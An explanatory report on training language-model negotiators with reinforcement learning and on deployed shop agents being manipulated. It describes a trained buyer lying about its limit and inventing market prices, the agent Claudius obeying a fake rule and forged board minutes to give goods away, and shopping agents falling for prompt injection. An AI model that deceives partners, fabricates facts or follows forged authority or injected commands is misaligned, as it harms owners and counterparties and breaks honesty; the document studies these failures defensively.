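Reinforcement learning can train an agent to bargain without labelled examples of the right replies, because it only needs a score for each deal's outcome. The simplest score is the agent's own profit, which falls with every needless concession, whether flattery, an invented rule or a low offer caused it. But a fair concession to an honest partner also lowers that score. To preserve such concessions, a developer can use a training rule that favours generosity only towards partners who return it.

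### A buyer trained on price alone

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer model by rewarding it for its own profit. The buyer began as Qwen3-30B, an ordinary assistant model, and the seller was an unmodified copy of the same model. They haggled over 802 products that had Amazon price histories. Each side could send up to six messages, and every message included a formal move such as an offer or a refusal.

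If the two sides agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. When the budget exceeds the cost, R is the buyer's share of the surplus. When it doesn't, any price the seller can accept gives a negative reward, and walking away gives zero. A bid above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1.

One test product was a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and soon paid $56, which earned it a reward of zero. After training, it opened at $10 and paid $30, which earned it a reward of about 0.79 (26 / 32.76).

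Liu and colleagues describe four phases over the 60 training steps. In the first 12 steps, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. By about step 20 it was opening so low that sellers often walked away, and the share of negotiations ending in a deal reached its lowest point. Over the next ten steps it raised its opening offers slightly, and that share recovered. From step 30 its opening offers fell again, but this time it closed about 90% of the possible deals.

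Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. They may be partly right, but the buyer could also have learned when to raise its bid and by how much. They don't report a test in which the trained buyer made the same offers without messages.

The cologne transcript suggests that the buyer's words helped. With its final offer, the buyer wrote, "I can go no higher", although it had another $26 to spend. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that the buyer had capped its offer at $30, and it then accepted. One transcript can't show how often the buyer lied, but nothing in the reward discouraged lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also found that training for profit made bargainers less honest.

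The seller still made $6.76 on the cologne, so it wasn't exploited in the strict sense of selling at a loss. That couldn't happen in these negotiations because the software blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

### Begging, insulting and unyielding sellers

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained buyer under pressure by giving the seller one of three personas. The begging seller acted desperate and pleaded for a better price at every turn. The insulting seller used threats and abuse, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 played the seller without a persona. The table compares the trained buyer with GPT-5.4, an ordinary assistant model, playing the buyer with high reasoning effort. Liu and colleagues give two different scores for GPT-5.4 against the insulting and unyielding sellers, so the table includes both.

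| Seller | Trained buyer's score | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4's score | GPT-5.4's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.766 | 92% | 0.402 | 92% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 77% | 0.380 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73% | 0.126 or 0.227 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40% | −0.001 or 0.026 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | 75% | 0.182 | 91% |

The trained buyer outscored GPT-5.4 against every seller, but its lead reflects harder bargaining more than resistance to pleas. Liu and colleagues present the lead as robustness to hostile and manipulative opponents, although the buyer was already far ahead against the neutral seller. Begging lowered its score by about 0.07 and GPT-5.4's by about 0.02. Insults lowered the trained buyer's score by 0.27 and GPT-5.4's by either 0.18 or 0.28, depending on which of GPT-5.4's scores is correct.

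The trained buyer's scores under pressure are also hard to reconcile with its deal rates. A failed negotiation scores zero, so a buyer that closes 77% of deals and takes 70% of the surplus in each should average about 0.54. Liu and colleagues report 0.695 for the begging seller. If 0.54 is right, begging lowered the trained buyer's score by about 0.23, which would make it look even more sensitive to pleas.

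A lower score can mean that the buyer lost the deal rather than gave in. A seller told to beg for a better price may hold out for one, and a stubborn buyer will then lose the deal. That would explain why the trained buyer closed fewer deals with the begging seller. GPT-5.4 scored close to zero against the unyielding seller mainly because it rarely reached a deal, and zero is a reasonable result when the other side won't compromise.

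Training did prevent a more serious mistake, bidding above budget. Before training, the buyer did this in 10% of negotiations with the neutral seller, 19% with the insulting one and 37% with the unyielding one. After training, it did so in at most 1.2%. This protects the buyer against exploitation in the strict sense, and the buyer doesn't need to recognise manipulation because it only has to compare a price with its own budget.

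GPT-5.4 never bid above its budget in these tests, so some models may not need the penalty. However, none of the personas invented rules or described false technical faults. Those tactics made GPT-5.2 accept losing deals when Wang and colleagues searched for profitable attacks.

### What hard bargaining costs the other side

The trained buyer took about 84% of the surplus when it reached a deal with the neutral seller. For the lathe, that share would mean a price of about $965, which is $65 above the owner's minimum. Including failed deals, the neutral sellers kept roughly 15% of the available surplus with the trained buyer and 52% with GPT-5.4. The reward does not encourage the buyer to treat an honest seller better than a dishonest one.

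With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed only 75% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91%. The trained buyer's owner still came out ahead because the better prices more than made up for the lost purchases.

Bargaining hard doesn't always mean closing fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The model with the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals, by opening aggressively and then conceding enough to reach agreement. As the buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals.

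Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, and their results show how much the details of the reward matter. Training the models to imitate example negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed the drop in deals but eroded the gains in surplus share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. Liu and colleagues used a reward that gives zero for walking away and a negative score for a losing deal, so the buyer could learn that walking away is better.

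### Polite commitment

An agent can become firmer without becoming rude. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter assistant model separately on six tasks, including dividing goods, haggling and scheduling meetings. Their method, SocialRL, bases the reward only on what the agent's own side gets from the final outcome.

In three of the games, the reward uses a fair agreement only as a benchmark. Suppose the fair agreement would give the agent 0.6 of the most it could get. Reaching 0.6 earns a reward of 0.54, and reaching 0.8 earns 0.82, so the agent still gains by taking more than the fair amount.

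The table shows how the agent's messages changed in four of the games. Firm messages contain phrases such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable".

| Game | Polite, before | Polite, after | Firm, before | Firm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing camping supplies | 16% | 59% | 1% | 11% |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 8% | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| Buying or selling a used item | 53% | 51% | 3% | 23% |
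| Negotiating a job contract | 35% | 40% | 2% | 43% |

Hua and colleagues call this style "polite commitment", meaning clear limits in courteous language. Training also changed the agent's offers. In one negotiation, its target price was $209 for an item listed at $275. Before training, it opened at $209 and eventually paid the full $275. After training, it offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and settled at $190.

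Some of the improvement came from the model learning not to reveal its target price. As a buyer in the used-goods game, the original model revealed this price in 53% of its messages, compared with 1% after it had imitated example negotiations. An agent can withhold this price without lying, so this part of the training needn't make an honest partner less able to trust what it writes.

But the same imitation training also taught the agent to make things up. The share of its messages that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 4% to 30%, although the game gave it no such information. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that some of these references were fabricated. An honest seller who believed them might lower a price for no good reason, even if the buyer was courteous.

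Partners also got fewer agreements in the scheduling task. The trained agent arranged a meeting in 74% of cases, compared with 92% for a version not yet trained on scheduling, although both sides always had a free time in common. The meetings it did arrange suited its owner better. This loyalty is useful if the other side is trying to impose on the owner, but the reward was the same when a colleague simply needed to meet. The study tested ordinary conflicts of interest and didn't separately measure resistance to flattery, guilt or invented rules.

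### Advantage Alignment

An agent that needs to keep working with the same partners has a reason to treat them well. Piche and colleagues used this incentive in Advantage Alignment, a method they adapted from small neural networks to language models. Each agent is rewarded only for its own payoffs, not for joint welfare, but the training rule also takes the partner's payoffs into account, with a weight that depends on how the game has gone for the agent.

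The credit for the agent's choices in round t is

Cₜ = Aₜ + βγBₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ, summed over all earlier rounds k.

Training makes everything the agent wrote in that round more likely if Cₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The terms are:

- Aₜ is the agent's advantage, meaning how much better it did from round t onwards than it usually does in the same circumstances.
- Bₜ is the partner's advantage, measured in the same way.
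- The sum adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. Since γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more.
- β sets how strongly the second part of the formula affects training. At β = 0, only the agent's own payoff matters.

The formula resembles the reward r₁ + λr₂ discussed earlier, but βγ times the sum replaces the fixed weight λ. This weight is positive when the agent has been doing well and negative when it has been doing badly.

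In Trust-and-Split, the coin-dividing game with private hands, Piche and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 0.96, so βγ is 1.92. Suppose the agent gives up some coins, so that it loses 0.5 and its partner gains 1. If the sum over earlier rounds is 1, the credit is −0.5 + 1.92 = 1.42, and training encourages the generous move. If the sum is −1, the credit is −0.5 − 1.92 = −2.42, and training discourages it. After bad rounds the rule favours moves that hurt the partner, which is how the agent learns to punish.

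This rule fixes sum-of-rewards training's problem with pure transfers, because handing over money after bad rounds counts against the agent twice. After good rounds, though, the rule can favour a pure gift, so an opponent might in principle cooperate for a while and then ask for one.

Calculating an advantage requires an estimate of the usual result in the same circumstances. Piche and colleagues play several games from the same random seed, so that each game deals the same hands, and compare each result with the average of the others. This group baseline, as they call it, prevents a message from getting credit for a result that came from a lucky hand. They also keep a buffer of past opponents, and in half the training games the agent plays an earlier version of itself.

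Piche and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The table shows the average score over three training runs when the resulting agents played copies of themselves.

| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No buffer of past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Own payoff only (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
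| Two greedy agents, for comparison | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

The partner term was the only part of the method that mattered in all three games. The buffer was essential in Split No-Comm, where agents divide goods without messages, but made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. The group baseline was essential in Trust-and-Split, where hidden hands and free-form messages make the results noisier. These scores measure how well agents cooperate with copies of themselves, so they don't show which part of the method protects against a greedy opponent.

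### Greedy and generous partners

Piche and colleagues did test that protection for the full method. The next table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the partner's points in brackets where the two differ. All three types of agent started from the same small model.

| Agent | With its own type | With a greedy agent | With a sum-of-rewards cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 50.6 (17.5) |
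| Sum-of-rewards cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 (50.6) | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 (30.0) | 44.9 (37.1) |

Against greedy opponents, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 1.3 points less than they could have by always claiming everything, so they were exploited only slightly. The greedy agents earned 30.0 points, less than the 41.6 that Advantage Alignment agents earned when they cooperated with one another.

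Advantage Alignment agents averaged 44.9 points against sum-of-rewards cooperators, who averaged 37.1. But two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and these averages include them. If those two treated the cooperators as other greedy agents did, the remaining six averaged about 43.0 points, and the cooperators they played averaged about 43.6. By this rough estimate, the two greedy runs could account for the whole gap.

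In Split No-Comm, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 points, while the scripted cooperator they played against earned 102.7. Leaving out two greedy runs narrows the gap to about 131 to 114 but doesn't remove it, so even the successful agents probably took advantage of a partner that never retaliated. A reciprocating agent has little reason to be fair to a partner that will cooperate regardless.

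### An attacker that learned to cooperate

Piche and colleagues then froze the parameters of their Advantage Alignment agents and trained new opponents against them, rewarding each opponent only for its own points in Trust-and-Split. The same kind of opponent had learned to lie to GPT-OSS-120B about which hand beats which. The new opponents gained no such edge over the Advantage Alignment agents and learned to cooperate instead.

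This is a demanding test because the attacker could adjust to the agent's weaknesses, while the agent couldn't learn from earlier games. The attacker could also write anything, so it had a chance to find out if cooperating for a few rounds and then asking for gifts was an easy way to profit.

The result is less informative about manipulation in general. The attacker was a small model that improved by trial and error, so it could learn only from messages it happened to write. Nobody gave it flattery, guilt appeals or false official notices to try. A search like the one Wang and colleagues ran with GPT-5.2 might find messages this attacker never tried.

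It's also unclear whether the agents resisted manipulative messages or only responded to greedy claims. In a published example, an Advantage Alignment agent's partner claimed coins it should have left to that agent. The Advantage Alignment agent claimed greedily in a later round and went back to cooperating once its partner did. Such an agent could believe every message and still be hard to exploit, as long as it noticed unfair claims afterwards. Trust-and-Split makes unfair claims easy to notice because it reveals both hands and both claims after each round.

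### Failed training runs

In the two greedy runs, the probabilities the model used when writing diverged from those the trainer used when updating it. The faulty updates then damaged the model's language, and the model often stopped following the required format. A developer could detect such a failure by having the agent play a copy of itself and checking for a score near 27.5. Discarding the run would waste about 48 hours on one H100 processor.

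Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo3 7B without adjusting the settings, and all three runs broke down, producing malformed text after about 400 training steps. The successful language-model results therefore come only from the Qwen-2.5 family. Better settings might help, but if β is too large, agents can raise their credit by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

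The trainer also needs to know the partner's payoffs, which is easy when a developer trains copies of one model in a game with fixed rules but hard when the partner belongs to another company. The agent no longer needs this information after training.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement in small agents that don't use language. The agent estimates its partner's interests by evaluating how good the situation would be for itself if the two swapped places. It learns one policy that adds this estimate to its own expected payoff and another that subtracts it, and switches between them according to how the partner behaves. A single agent of this kind got ordinary self-interested learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. But the method requires both sides to have the same available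 actions and basic incentives, so it wouldn't fit a sale between a buyer and a seller.

### Cooperation from profit training

Agents trained on their own payoff can learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* with small sequence models playing a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learning model and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. It had to work out which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves.

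When the models trained only against another learner, or knew their opponent's type from the start, they ended up defecting. This helps explain why a buffer of the agent's own past versions didn't produce cooperation by itself in the experiments by Piche and colleagues. Such a buffer may be much less varied than a pool of random strategies.

Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to models extorting each other, which makes the result less reassuring. A model that adapts to its opponent within a game is open to extortion, in which the opponent makes cooperation the model's best reply but keeps most of the gains. They confirmed this by fixing the parameters of a model trained on the random strategies and training a new opponent against it. The opponent learned to extort the fixed model. When two extortionate models trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

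A deployed language model resembles the fixed model in that test. It can adapt during a conversation, but its parameters stay the same while an attacker practises against it. Cooperation that depends on both sides being able to pressure each other could fail when only one side keeps learning, although Weis and colleagues didn't show that a new opponent could extort the fully trained models.

### Which method treats honest partners better?

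Trust-and-Split provides the best comparison because the game and the starting model were the same. Sum-of-rewards cooperators, which had no incentive to lie, earned more than twice as much with Advantage Alignment agents as with agents trained only for profit. Advantage Alignment agents therefore let an honest partner keep much of the benefit of cooperation, whereas the profit-trained agents exploited that partner.

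The bargaining studies mostly measured what the agent's own side gained. They show that profit training can make an agent bargain firmly and stay within its budget, but they give little reason to expect it to treat honest partners fairly. The buyer left neutral sellers 15% of the surplus, which is evidence against fair treatment. But those sellers were also trying to get the best price, so the figure doesn't show how the buyer would respond to someone who opened with a fair offer.

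Advantage Alignment also depends on the two sides meeting again. In the first round there are no earlier advantages to add up, so the formula reduces to Cₜ = Aₜ, the agent's own advantage. In a one-round game, Advantage Alignment is therefore the same as profit training. The lathe's owner will sell it once, probably to a stranger, and the owner's agent can't withdraw future cooperation from a buyer who won't return. Reciprocity could still help if a marketplace kept records of how buyers had treated other sellers, but the agent would have to judge whether those records were true.

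## Have agents in use been talked into concessions, and what helped?

The lathe sale is a made-up example, but language models have run shops with real stock, and customers have often talked them into lowering prices or giving away goods. These agents were ordinary assistant models instructed to make a profit, and none was trained with a cooperative reward.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked it.

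Customers talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It seems to have given in to the employee's criticism as easily as it had to requests for discounts.

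Anthropic gives no total for the discounts, and they may not have been the shop's biggest loss. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices to eager customers without checking what the cubes cost, so nobody needed to deceive it. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

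An agent can run a business badly without being exploited. Andon Labs also has an agent, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded its takings. With so few sales, discounts can hardly be the main problem. Mona also doesn't grant every request. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a staff member recalls asking for a proper sandwich fridge and getting a cheaper cold plate.

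Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. That fits the laboratory evidence, but the shop experiment didn't include a model without such training for comparison. Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so its training had apparently taught it to resist dangerous requests without teaching it to protect the shop's money.

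### Procedures and a second agent

Anthropic then moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and changed how the shop worked. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. It had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

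These procedures help because they give the agent a figure to compare with the customer's request. They don't require it to detect a lie.

Anthropic also added a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and free items halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. It suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash's management.

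Anthropic reports that better prompts also reduced unwise discounts. But by then its staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, and nobody tested the old and new versions on the same customers, so the improvement can't be credited to any single change.

Some false claims still worked. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. The false claim didn't directly cost the shop money, but it briefly put a customer in charge.

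### The Wall Street Journal's free snacks

In November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom try both versions. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, described this in an article that To Vima republished. The first version kept to its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it, before nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel.

One journalist, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually declared an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", which was meant to last a day. Rob Barry, another journalist, then told Claudius it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity and had to stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 "for marketing purposes", a live fish and some wine, and gave them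 all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

Barry's claim is an invented norm of the kind that worked best in Wang and colleagues' searches. It apparently took far less effort than Long's role-play, but the earlier role-play may have made Claudius easier to persuade. A controlled test would have tried each tactic on a fresh copy of the agent.

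The second version ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its manager. For a while it refused to cut prices or order special items. Long then produced a document saying that the business existed to promote "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's staff, along with forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion between the two agents, and everything became free again.

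Requiring Cash's approval failed here because the forgery undermined Cash's own authority. Cash could not independently ask the real owners whether a board existed, and it heard about the meeting from the agent it was supposed to supervise. It would be safer to let only the owners change the agents' powers, through a channel that customers couldn't write to. In the customer-support experiment by Basta and colleagues, most models handled pressure well when they had a trustworthy system note to check.

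Anthropic and Andon Labs said instead that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as the conversation filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. That could explain the 140-message role-play, but it is less convincing for the forged minutes, which gave a specific reason to stop charging. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public.

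### A forged letter that failed

By June 2026, Andon Labs had a newer agent called Vendo, and about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune magazine tried to break it. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic’s vending machine became an AI café in just 12 months*, a repost of Fortune's story, says Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. It also rejected a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior leaders and told it to treat a request as officially sanctioned.

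This looks like progress since the newsroom trial, but the tests may not be comparable. When Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs responded to the result, he talked about how hard it is to get illegal goods from AI systems. If the letter was meant to obtain something illegal, ordinary safety training could explain the refusal. Claudius had also refused dangerous orders in the month it gave away a tungsten cube. A forged letter asking for half-price crisps would have been a better test of whether Vendo protects its owner's money.

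Petersson also told Fortune (2026) that Andon's agents do better in simpler businesses. A vending machine is simpler to run than a café, which involves baristas, contractors and city regulators. A shop agent's record may therefore overstate how well the same model would resist manipulation elsewhere.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that people usually try to fool each of its deployed agents several times a day. At that rate, even a trick that rarely works will probably succeed before long. Andon Labs periodically uses a reasoning model to check records of its agents' activity for misbehaviour. These reviews can reveal a bad discount, but only after the sale, when the customer may already have eaten the product.

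### Agents on both sides of a sale

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a marketplace in which agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and the agents then bargained without human help. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

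The trial shows how much an ordinary model's bargaining ability can matter, but it is weak evidence about deliberate manipulation because nobody set out to cheat anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two of the runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was only $12, but for the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer.

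One participant asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Bargaining for a worn folding bicycle priced at $75, the agent wrote about the holes in its boots and wiping away a tear, mentioned the bicycle's faults, and offered $55. The seller's agent, running on Opus, proposed $65, halfway between the two prices. In another run, with Haiku selling the same bicycle to the same buyer, the price was $38. The buyer's agent was told to play the same character both times, so the lower price may reflect the weaker seller model more than the sad story. But this is a single comparison, and the agents' messages will have differed between runs.

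Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly affect whether its items sold, or prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. This fits the tournament by Sadab and colleagues, in which the choice of persuader mattered little when nobody had searched for a profitable approach.

The owners didn't notice when a weaker agent cost them money. On a fairness scale where 4 was the midpoint, they rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and those made by Haiku at 4.06. A developer who relies on complaints may therefore be slow to find out that an agent is too generous.

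A much larger competition, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave contestants more reason to try tricks. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people wrote instructions for language-model agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents tended to do better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share of the value. These are correlations across agents whose instructions differed in many ways, so warmth may not have caused the better results. Warm agents may also just reach more agreements, as the happy buyers did in the experiment by Luca and colleagues.

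One contestant's agent used prompt injection to trick others into revealing private information about their position. Once a buyer knows the lowest price a seller will accept, it can offer just above that without further deception. An agent can't reveal its owner's limit if the limit isn't in its instructions, but it then needs another way to check whether an offer is acceptable. Separate software that returns only yes or no could do this check, although a buyer could still work out the limit by making many offers.

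### Shopping agents and fake deals

Purchasing agents face sellers who want their attention as well as their money. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents chose among businesses, some of which used manipulative messages. These included false credentials, claims of popularity, warnings about competitors and prompt injection. The customers' agents were ordinary models, and the results differed sharply between them:

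- Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attacks.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was affected by strong prompt injection.
- GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection.
- GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses that used false authority or claims of popularity.

The main danger for GPT-4o was commands hidden in a business's text. For the two smaller models, ordinary sales talk was also a main danger, and a filter for commands would not catch it.

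These models are now old, but newer results show a similar spread. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported on a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping in 6,156 runs. They fell for an obviously fake offer in 37% of cases, and only Claude Opus never did. Choosing a resistant model is probably the simplest protection for a buyer, though it is no guarantee. The model that resisted every attack in Microsoft's market and the one that accepted forged board minutes in the *Journal*'s newsroom were both Sonnet models.

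### Rules written from past attacks

Developers who can't change a model can add defensive rules to its prompt. Wang and colleagues turned the messages that had worked for their profit-seeking attackers into short rules for the target's prompt. In ultimatum bargaining, where each side has a private cost of 30, the rules raised GPT-5.2's average surplus from −13.1 to +9.3.

GPT-5.2's positive average means that it still made some profitable deals under the rules, since refusing every offer would have averaged zero. But its average was less than half of the 20 it would have got from an even split.

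The improvement may also depend on the attacker, because Wang and colleagues tested the rules mainly against the same attacker whose messages had inspired them. A new search could look for lies that the rules don't mention. Success against that attacker also doesn't show how the rules would affect an honest partner. A rule such as "ignore the other side's account of the regulations" would make an agent disregard a real price cap as well as an invented one. In the experiment by Basta and colleagues, users managed to correct half as many of GPT-6 Luna's errors when it was told to change its answers only for good evidence.

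A price floor has less of this problem, because it would turn away an honest partner only when the deal would leave the agent's owner worse off. Software could have enforced the floor without reading any messages, by blocking every deal that gave GPT-5.2 less than its cost of 30. Each losing deal would then have become a refusal worth zero, so GPT-5.2's average could not have been negative.

The agent must not be able to override the minimum price. Seymour Cash, another agent, told Claudius "No pricing under 50% margin", but this was only a message, and customers could persuade Seymour Cash too. A checkout system that refused any price below cost would have stopped the free snacks, regardless of what the board had supposedly decided. The owner would then have to approve genuine giveaways separately. A minimum price also doesn't prevent concessions above it. The lathe seller's agent could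 still give an impostor a school discount and sell at $935, because the owner's minimum is $900.

### Asking other sellers

Reciprocity could extend to strangers if sellers shared reports on the buyers they had dealt with. A greedy buyer would then have a reason to behave well, since lying to one seller could lose it later deals with others.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested self-interested language-model agents that shared written judgements of one another. These judgements helped the agents cooperate with those who had treated others well and withhold cooperation from those who hadn't. The system withstood colluding liars in most of the settings tested but failed in some. The judgements are themselves cheap talk, so agents can lie in them without direct penalty.

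Suppose six honest sellers report that a buyer broke its promises, and four of the buyer's accomplices praise it. A simple count gives 40% favourable reports, which is still a warning. With ten accomplices, the share rises to 62.5%, and the buyer looks fairly trustworthy. A marketplace can make this manipulation harder by accepting reports only from accounts that have completed a paid sale with the buyer. The accomplices could still trade with the buyer, but they would pay the marketplace's fees each time.

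Someone also has to know about a deception to report it. A lathe seller who never learned that the school was made up would leave a good review. Reputation therefore works better against broken promises, which the victim eventually notices, than against false claims of hardship that nobody checks.

### Making the promise binding

A contract reduces the need for trust by penalizing broken promises. In Susan and Roberto's joint venture, if only one partner slacked, the slacker received 8 and the one who worked received 5. Suppose they sign a contract under which a lone slacker pays the other 2.

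| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 7, 6 |
| Susan: low effort | 6, 7 | 6, 6 |

Susan and Roberto now each do better by working hard, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 would have this effect. Neither has to believe the other's promise, but someone has to be able to observe their effort and collect the payment.

The same idea would deal with the false promise to buy three more lathes. The owner's agent could charge the full $1,100 and have the marketplace hold $250 of it, then return it once the buyer has bought the other three. An honest school would still get its discount, though a month late, and an impostor would have paid the full price.

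A mediator is a third party that acts for anyone who delegates the decision to it. In the original venture, without the contract, it could work hard for both Susan and Roberto if both delegate, and slack for the one who delegates if the other doesn't. If Roberto delegates, Susan earns 7 by delegating too, 6 by slacking on her own and 5 by working on her own. If he doesn't, the mediator slacks for her, which is her best reply to whatever he does. So delegating is never worse for her, and it protects her against a partner who only pretends to cooperate.

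*CoopEval* (2026) compared contracts and mediators with reputation and repeated play in four games of this kind. Without any of these mechanisms, ordinary models that met only once consistently defected. Contracts and mediators were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate, while repeated play worked much less well when an agent's partners kept changing. These results suggest that binding terms would work better than reciprocity in a large marketplace.

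Binding terms can also commit an agent to a bad deal. When an engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought in January, Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to agree. Cash proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose. Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The engineer hadn't lied about anything, but a dishonest customer could have proposed a legal contract with worse terms, and the shop would then have had to honour it.
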